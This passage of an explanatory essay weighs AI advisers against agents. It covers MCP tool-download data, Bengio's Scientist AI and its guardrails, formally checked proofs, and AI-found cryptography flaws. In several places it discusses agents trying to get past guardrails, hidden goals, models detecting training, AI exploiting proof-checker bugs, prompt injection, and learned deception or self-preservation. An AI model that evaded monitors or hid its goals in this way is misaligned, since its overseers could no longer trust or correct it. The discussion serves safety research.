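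Gwern argues that an AI can learn more from the same number of experiments if it chooses them itself. Similarly, a medical trial that examines its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. Gwern adds a short proof that being able to act never makes an AI do worse, because an agent can always refrain from acting and behave like an adviser. The proof has the same form as the argument that another tool never shrinks R(T), and a similar limitation. It shows what an agent could achieve once it had learned when not to act, but not how much it would gain.

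Many of Gwern's examples are choices an AI could make without access to the outside world, such as which part of a text to concentrate on, how long to compute and which data to train on. The argument gives developers a reason to let a system direct its own thinking and, in some fields, its own experiments, but much less reason to let it spend money or contact people.

### Testing the economic prediction

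If the economic argument is right, people who connect AI to other software should increasingly choose tools that act. Stein's study of 177,436 public tools allows a partial test. Tools for the Model Context Protocol come in packages called servers, each usually connecting an AI to one service or program. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the server directory Smithery and found 73,338 candidate servers. Removing duplicates, unrated entries, pages that were not servers and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388.

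An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each tool's name and description and classified the tool as reading, analysing or acting. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified a sample of 100 tools without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The classification of tools as narrow or general is less reliable, with 72% agreement.

Stein estimated popularity from monthly downloads on two registries that programmers use to install software. Only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools in total, had download figures. Each download of a server counts once for every tool on it. If a server with three reading tools and two action tools has 100 downloads, it adds 300 to the reading total and 200 to the action total, even if everyone who installed it only wanted to read.

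The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. Monthly downloads grew even faster, from about 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Stein's totals for the whole period also show that action tools made up a far larger share of downloads than of tools.

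| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove most of the increase. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of general servers involved the ability to act. The possible uses of these tools are the hardest to list in advance.

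Published accounts of the study give different starting shares. The paper and Stein's research page at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give 27%, while Stein's blog post for the institute gives 24%. None of them explains the difference, but the blog post probably uses an earlier version of the data. It counts 46 servers able to make payments in January 2025, where the paper counts 47, and reports signs of AI assistance in 38% of tools, where the paper reports 36%. Its figures for both also end in January 2026, a month before the paper's. The rise is large from either starting share, and the exact baseline matters little because the protocol had only just appeared in November 2024 and few people were using it.

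### What downloads leave out

Download counts show that people installed a server, but not whether an AI ever used its tools. They also miss tools that run on a provider's own computers or that come built into a chatbot. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The figures also depend on a few very popular servers. On one of the two registries, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying some of them could noticeably change the result.

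The study does not include private tools. A bank that connects an AI to its own payment system has no reason to publish the connection, so the study may miss some of the most consequential access. In the public data, most action tools are used for work of medium importance, such as editing files. Payment tools are a growing exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

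The study also cannot compare agents with advisers directly. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then acts on it may never install a server, so the count leaves out much of the use that Karnofsky had in mind. People can also require human approval when an AI has action tools. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The downloads support Gwern's prediction that people would want AI that can act, but they don't show that people have stopped checking what it does or that systems that act learn better.

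A server's popularity is also no evidence that it is safe, so a large number of installations is no substitute for an inspection. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the software company Island scanned 33,563 versions of servers and found at least one possible security concern in 49% of them. Island prioritised 36% for review but did not classify them as having confirmed vulnerabilities, so the scan doesn't show how many were dangerous.

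### How many tools there are to choose from

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, counts 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, collected from seven public directories in May 2026. That is almost four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Cohere searched more directories and Stein applied stricter rules about which servers to include.

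Cohere counted the tools developers have chosen to build, whether or not anyone uses them. It also asked a language model whether each tool could carry out a whole task from a US government database of occupations. Tools that only inform a worker, or handle one step of a process that a person coordinates, did not qualify. Only 2.6% of the tools passed, and 419 of 923 occupations had no matching tools. Cohere treats the 2.6% as a minimum because its count misses tools that companies keep private, and some of the 419 occupations may have such tools.

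The low figure limits what anyone can conclude from the rise of action tools. A tool can change something outside the model and still leave a person in charge of the job. For example, an AI might update a customer's record while an employee decides how to handle the complaint. Most public tools fall between Karnofsky's adviser, which changes nothing, and an agent that does the whole job. However, a tool that fails Cohere's test on its own may pass it when combined with others, since an agent can link several small tools into a complete task.

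Both counts would be less informative about a superintelligence. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, and notes that tracking public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. A superintelligence with a code interpreter could do that from the start. Its tool list might include only the interpreter, and the tools it wrote for itself would not appear in any directory.

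## An AI that predicts but has no goals: Bengio's Scientist AI

Developers train today's models instead of writing them line by line, and training can produce goals that nobody intended. This undermines Karnofsky's argument that an adviser would have no goals because its programmers would never write any in. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thinks a different kind of training could prevent unintended goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without preferring any outcome.

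### Removing the motive

The proposal starts from three properties that make something an agent, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the ways an agent can act on the world, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Unlike a chess program that tries to win, one that only estimates White's chance of winning is not goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three properties to threaten human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

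Withholding tools reduces a system's affordances and so shrinks R(T), the set of outcomes it can reach. But a system with goals can still pursue them through whatever affordances remain, including the people who read its answers. Removing goals is meant to reduce P, the probability that the system brings about a harmful outcome. A Scientist AI might be able to write a manipulative answer, but it would have no goal to advance by doing so.

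The design also limits the system's affordances. Its only output is a probability, and each well-posed question has exactly one correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained system would have no choice about its answer. A real system would only approximate that answer. If a question has an impossible premise, however, any answer is mathematically valid. A system with a hidden goal could exploit that freedom, so the designers want it to reject such questions.

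Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two standard training methods. Models trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter or deceive them. The full version of Scientist AI would use neither. Bengio hopes to train a system that never develops goals, whereas the counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles were meant to restrain a system that already had the goal of obtaining reward.

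### Theories first, answers second

Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories. The weight of each theory depends on how simple it is and how well it fits:

Weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The designers then scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The answer to a question is:

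P(answer) = sum over all theories of weight × P(answer if that theory is true)

Suppose two theories explain a new drug's trial results equally well, but one predicts a 1% chance of liver damage and the other predicts 60%. If both are equally simple, the system gives each half the weight and answers 30.5%. If the 60% theory takes three more bits to state, its weight falls to one ninth and the answer falls to about 7.6%, which is still a clear warning. Ordinary training might produce a system that uses only the 1% theory, since it fits the data just as well, and answers 1%.

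Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network must learn to approximate the average. It can train on examples generated by the world model, much as Go programs surpassed people by training on games generated from a page of rules. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make the answers more accurate even without new data. By 2025, however, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised problems with short theories, using networks much smaller than the leading models.

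The preference for short theories should also make hidden goals less likely. If pursuing a goal took ten extra bits of instructions, the theory's weight would be divided by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This penalty helps only if an honest theory of similar length fits the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues say the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

Another problem is that much human writing is false or self-serving. If the training data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records that someone wrote it and separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. It could then learn from dishonest writing without learning to lie. The same labelling offers some protection against prompt injection. If a web page contains text telling an AI to ignore its instructions, the system treats that text as evidence about the page, not as a command.

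### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) followed in July 2026 with a formal safety case that requires training to be *consequence-invariant*. Developers may score a prediction against a fixed set of data, but never by the effects of releasing it. An oracle that earns rewards when its published predictions come true could learn to cause bank runs by predicting them. Consequence-invariant training never rewards the system for causing a bank run, although the system can still foresee that a gloomy forecast would cause one. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate software chooses among them by a written rule that people can audit.

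The safety case then bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Untrained predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

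Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

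The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. A single blind spot, such as failing to recognise that flattery can be harmful, could cause all 10,000 errors in the example at once, and R might then be far larger than the example suggests. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. A search that finds many dangerous predictors would disprove a low estimate of R, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

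### Checking another AI's actions

Other developers may build agents anyway, so Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The check would run as follows:

1. The agent submits the patch for approval.
2. Scientist AI considers the plausible meanings of the safety rule, because a phrase such as "serious harm" can have several.
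3. It estimates the probability that installing the patch would violate at least one of them.
4. Separate software compares the estimate with a threshold and blocks the patch if the estimate is too high.

The threshold determines which mistakes the guardrail makes. In the invented example below, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful. The guardrail's estimates are accurate on average. For instance, of the actions it rates as 10% to 50% likely to be harmful, about 20% are.

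| Block at or above | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 140 |
| 1% | 1 | 431 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% stops nine more harmful actions and blocks 291 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a harmful action costs H and blocking a harmless one costs c, blocking an action with probability p of harm is cheaper on average when:

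p > c / (c + H)

Suppose a needless delay costs $50 and losing a database without a backup costs $50 million. The threshold should then be about one in a million. Estimates that fine are very hard to check against experience, because it takes millions of similar cases to distinguish a risk of one in a million from three in a million. For an irreversible loss of control, the harm H would be even greater and there would be no past cases to learn from.

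Small risks can also accumulate. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows them all, and the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or more than 99%. Keeping the total near 1% would require a threshold of about 0.001% per action. The safety case includes a proposal for a running budget for total risk, but leaves the details to future work. It also relies on the assumption that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which may be false if the agent is controlling a ventilator or stopping a cyberattack.

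All these figures apply only to an agent that isn't trying to get past the guardrail. An agent that is trying would look for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, so a guardrail with a good average record could still fail against it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, which means a superintelligent agent needs a superintelligent guardrail. Even then, they don't promise safety against an agent that hides its goals. *AI Safety* likewise treats the predictor as one layer of defence, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

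Developers could build a simpler guardrail sooner by adapting an existing language model to estimate harm and explain its reasons. But such a model has already learned by imitating people, so the argument that Scientist AI lacks goals would not apply to it.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A short script can turn a good predictor into part of an agent, as it can with an oracle. The script repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, and carries out the answers. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the whole system would pursue the goal written into the script.

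Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and don't claim that their design prevents it. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger, with security measures and laws to stop people from removing the screen. The argument about motive therefore addresses the risk that a predictor develops its own goals, but not the risk that its owner gives it one.

A goal written in the script still has an advantage over one hidden in a network's weights, because auditors could read it. But they would not necessarily foresee the plans the AI would produce. If the AI accurately predicts what a ruthless agent would do next, its answer may itself be a ruthless plan. Bengio and colleagues concede that asking for plans could bring back dangerous subgoals, such as gaining resources, because those help with almost any aim.

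Bengio eventually wants the predictor to do more than advise. In *Introducing LawZero*, the post that launched his non-profit research organisation, he says he wants to explore using it as a foundation for safe agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that the organisation is already researching such extensions.

### Whether science needs an AI that acts

Gwern argued that an AI learns faster if it chooses its own experiments. Scientist AI would also choose its experiments, but people would carry them out. The system would look for the experiment likely to reduce uncertainty most, and the results would become part of the data for the next round.

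A program can rank experiments by how much information they would provide, without preferring any particular result. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which both predict the same result provides no information. An experiment that must succeed under the first theory and fail under the second provides one bit, because the result shows which theory is right. The program might still rank a dangerous experiment highly, such as releasing an altered virus to see how it spreads, so a guardrail would have to screen the list. The designers would also exclude any plan to gain information by tampering with the equipment or the AI's own code.

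This is a good answer to the claim that research requires an autonomous AI. Some of the best-known scientific uses of AI, such as predicting how proteins fold, already work without one. But research would still have to wait while people run the experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes rival systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. *The AI Scientist* (Vector Institute, 2026) describes a similarly named but unrelated system that automates research from the first idea to the finished paper. One of the system's manuscripts passed peer review at a conference workshop.

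### Whether it can compete

The economic argument for agents applies to Scientist AI as much as to Karnofsky's adviser. According to the safety case, however, a predictor without goals can still be part of a system that uses tools. The surrounding software could search the web, query a database or run a simulation, then give the predictor the results as evidence. The software would be allowed to use a tool only to make the current answer more accurate, never to train the predictor to influence events. These rules allow tools that read and analyse, but an agent with action tools would need its own safety case.

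Bengio and colleagues also argue that their predictor could match a language model's ability to predict text, given the same data and computing power. They present this as a requirement for a future implementation, and no experiment has yet confirmed that it can be met. In their 2025 proposal, they acknowledge that commercial and military competition favours agents despite their dangers, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries would agree on limits more easily if a safer system offered many of the same benefits, but this depends on Scientist AI working well enough to substitute for agents.

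By late 2026, LawZero had funding and a detailed theory but had not published a test of a complete Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale, and in September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

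LawZero's publications include the safety case and a non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its research page also lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence of a text, and the models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. That is a reason to want a system with no motive to behave differently during training, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would be such a system. The safety case doesn't include a finished method for separating facts from claims in the training data, and the whole design relies on that step.

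### Aguirre's alternative: bar the combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes preventing superintelligence with a prohibition instead of a new training method. He would ban AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build systems that lack one of the three. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a general adviser might be highly intelligent but have little autonomy.

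Aguirre's list resembles Bengio's three properties but divides them differently. Aguirre's autonomy condition covers much of what Bengio separates into affordances and goal-directedness, and generality is a separate condition. The difference matters for a superintelligence that has goals but no tools, because Bengio would worry about its goals, while a regulator who judged autonomy by what the system can do unaided might allow it.

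Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* explains why he would rather prevent such agents than try to control them. It defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that people could not secure this control over a superintelligence, partly because they would be competing for it against a faster and better strategist. He expects superintelligent agents to absorb power from their owners instead of giving it to them.

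The argument from contest is weaker for a predictor that really has no goals, because the predictor wouldn't be trying to win, but it would still be difficult to understand. Bengio proposes that users could question each step of an explanation and see the probability the system assigns to it. According to the safety case, however, some of what a network has learned might never appear in words, so even a clear explanation could be incomplete.

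The two proposals could work together. Scientist AI on its own would probably be legal under Aguirre's rule, because it is general and intelligent but not autonomous. If its owner put it in a loop that carried out its suggestions, the resulting system could have all three properties, and the rule would forbid it. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to examine the software around the model, because the owner could add autonomy without changing the model.

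## Mathematics and cryptography: what an AI can do with almost no access to the world

Karnofsky's adviser and Bengio's predictor are safe only if their builders are right about what the AI is trying to do. Mathematicians can accept an AI's proof without knowing anything about its motives, because a computer can check every step. We can therefore use mathematics to see how much good an AI can do when it only reasons and has its reasoning checked, and cryptography, which rests on mathematics, to see what danger remains.

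The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected value. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof as a collection of text files. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI.

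### What Claude had to work with

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a member of staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem. Claude did not find a proof, but it raised the known minimum share of the function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

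By Alpöge's timeline, the successful attempt ran from 6 October to 16 November. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it without extensive expert guidance. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model and a gifted mathematician can do together.

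It is unclear which tools Claude had. The closest evidence comes from a related project in September, when an internal Anthropic model wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The model worked through a platform called prove2.me, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. It is nearly impossible to write millions of lines that pass a checker without running the checker along the way, so Claude could probably at least run code and save files.

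This task required no action tools that reach beyond the computers doing the work, though the case doesn't show what a model could do without any tools. An email account or a laboratory would have added little. More computing power would have helped, but Claude's owners supplied that, while the AI in Bostrom's story seizes it.

### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge wrote no ordinary paper. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a Lean proof works as follows:

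1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results.
3. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. If it has already accepted "n is even" and "if n is even, then n² is even", it accepts "n² is even". Without the second of these, it rejects the step.
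4. The theorem counts as proved only if every step passes.

The author's honesty and skill don't affect the outcome. Proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that writing such proofs used to be the main obstacle. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, ran to 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. The Fermat project produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

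The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the files, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same five theorems, which are the Riemann hypothesis and four statements of a more general hypothesis. All six kernels in his test accepted it after a five-hour run.

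### If the author wanted to cheat

A dishonest AI could get a false theorem past a checker only by exploiting a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a 2026 spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, partly because AI had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

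Running several checkers helps, since a bug in one may be absent from the others, but a superintelligence might find a flaw they share. Breitner therefore built a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The proof assumes the axioms of set theory, and the checker still runs on ordinary hardware, but these give an AI far fewer ways to cheat than a person's judgement would.

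The files themselves are a separate risk because, as with the oracle's warehouse program, people run what the AI wrote. Compiling Lean code can run instructions written by its author. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tested the Fermat proof, he first put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an "inert export", a copy of the proof that malicious code in the original files could not affect.

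An owner worried about this could keep the proof in the sandbox and let out only "accepted" or "rejected". That would reduce the output from 17 million lines to a single bit, which is a tighter limit than almost any on an oracle's answers. The AI could refuse to prove a true theorem, but it couldn't get a false statement accepted without breaking the checker. The drawback is that the owner wouldn't learn any of the ideas in the proof.

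### What the check leaves out

A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement says what people meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a number type that includes zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse. If someone had written it only for n = 4, a case that Fermat himself proved, the checker would accept a proof of that case, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem was settled.

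*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that people had written the statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib. Experts had vetted the wording before Claude proved it. Other results are harder to vet. Buzzard notes that an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and he had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and in about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily assume so.

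The safest arrangement is for people to write the statement first and the AI to supply only the proof. A superintelligence that wrote both could give a valid proof of something subtly different from what its owners had asked for.

The check doesn't provide understanding either. Nobody, Alpöge included, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end when Maier (2026) wrote *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a prose version at 60,000 pages. Alpöge had said it was more than 250,000, but later called that figure a joke. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen assumptions that he has not proved.

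This matters less for a theorem than it would for a plan. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, and anyone who wants to use it needs only the statement. But a proof that a trading program never spends more than its limit would not show how the program spends money within that limit. People who accepted the proof without understanding the program could still be wrong about everything else it does.

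### Which other work can be checked

The same method works wherever people can state exactly what they want and a computer can verify that the result matches. Breitner's checker shows that some software meets both conditions, but most of what people hope to get from a superintelligence meets them only partly.

| Work | What a computer can check in advance | What people must find out in the world |
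|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Every step of the proof | Nothing, if the statement is right |
| A computer program | Whether it meets a formal specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| A bridge | The calculations for an assumed load and strength of steel | Whether the ground, steel and traffic match the assumptions |
| A new drug | The calculations behind a proposed dose | Whether patients recover, and with what side effects |
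| A tax reform | Whether the sums add up | How people and companies respond |

In the lower rows, the check covers a model of the world, which may be wrong. People have to try the drug on patients, which takes time and puts some of them at risk. A government can't run a tax reform twice under identical conditions, and it may not be able to undo the effects. If an AI gives this kind of advice, people still have to judge its honesty and competence.

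Whether it is worth limiting an AI to checkable work depends partly on how broad its abilities are. Williams raises the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Its owners would give up little by accepting the limit, far less than the owners of a superintelligence would.

Work that can be checked isn't always safe. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. A developer can measure whether a new model scores higher, but can't tell from the score whether people will be able to control it.

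### When a correct answer is dangerous

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer confirm whom it is dealing with. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies did not name the algorithms or say which tools the models had.

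Discovering a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption can be dangerous even if the AI that finds it can't affect anything outside its own computer, because someone who learns of the weakness can exploit it. Easy checking protects mathematicians from a dishonest AI, but here it would also help an attacker, who could test a code-breaking method on a message without having to trust the AI that found it.

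Such knowledge can also change what an AI could do with the tools it already has. Owners use passwords, signed requests and encrypted connections to keep AI systems out of places they have no permission to enter, and these protections depend on cryptography. If a system could defeat them, R(T) would grow without anyone adding a tool to T. Nothing in the statement suggests that the models did this. People ran the tests, received the results and decided what to do with them, so the event was not a loss of control.

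The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that on 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Anthropic and OpenAI say there is no immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes this as a strong sign that no general collapse is near.

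None of the measures in the joint statement takes a tool away from a model. The companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, and to do so in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

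Anthropic and OpenAI defend the research by arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that others could make similar discoveries. The second argument is persuasive, since the two companies had already made theirs separately, but it also means that secrecy can only work for a while. In the meantime, as the Rupture Brief observes, only the two companies and the officials they consult have this knowledge. Bostrom had the same worry about the operator of an oracle. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Riemann proof, but publishing these methods for outsiders to check would also give them to attackers.

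An owner can disconnect a tool within minutes, but once a method for breaking cryptography has spread, the only remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography wherever it is used, which takes years. A superintelligence might produce such discoveries faster than people could adapt to them. Its owners would also have to recognise the danger of each discovery before sharing it. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their models' cryptographic abilities and knew what they had found, but a theorem on another subject could have a dangerous use that no reviewer notices, especially if its proof is millions of lines long.

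## What tools add: the same models with more and less access

An AI that proves theorems needs almost nothing from the outside world. Most other work depends more on tools. Testers can measure how much it depends on them by giving one model different kinds of access or several models the same access. In 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI reasoning, ran one model in two harnesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave three models the same connection to a simulated company network.

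### Ideal and reachable abilities

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish what an AI system could do in the best circumstances from what it can do in its current ones. They use the term "absolute capabilities" for the full set of behaviours it could show. Its affordances determine which of these it currently "has the opportunity to express", as Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* puts it. For example, an AI may know how to book a flight, but it can't book one without an affordance such as a browser or some other link to an airline.

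A system's access also includes whatever its current tools would let it obtain, so a test score always measures the model and its tools together.

Let S(m, T) be the score of model m with tools T. The gain from adding a tool t is:

Gain = S(m, T ∪ {t}) − S(m, T)

Adding a tool can't shrink R(T), the set of outcomes within a system's reach, but it can lower the system's score, so the gain may be negative. The gain also depends on the model, since a command line doesn't help a model that can't write a working command.

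A model with few tools may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but lacks the means to use it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model would be harmless with better access. This is one reason for auditors to examine each proposal to change an AI system's affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend.

### The same puzzles with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal, how the pieces behave and which moves lead to the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people needed, so an AI loses points for wasted moves as well as for failure.

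OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The adapted harness gave the model a better memory but did not add a browser or a code interpreter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses and gives fuller results for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In both harnesses, the model looks at the state of the game, reasons privately and chooses an action. The harnesses differ in what the model still has at the start of the next turn.

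- In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write for itself.
- In the adapted harness, it also keeps its private reasoning. When the conversation grows long, a process called compaction condenses it so that the model can go on using its earlier work.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
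|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one, come from different effort settings. The adapted harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Extra reasoning mostly helped in the standard harness but made little difference in the adapted one, probably because a model that still has its reasoning for the last move has less to work out before the next. At maximum effort the adapted harness also cost about $17,300, a third less than the roughly $26,100 for the standard one, so an owner would have reason to prefer it on both score and cost.

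OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured a large gain from the same two changes in its own tests of Astra.

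Astra's 99.9% took both a good harness and a stronger model than Sol. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but it reached only 38.3% on the public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting the harness for Astra's score.
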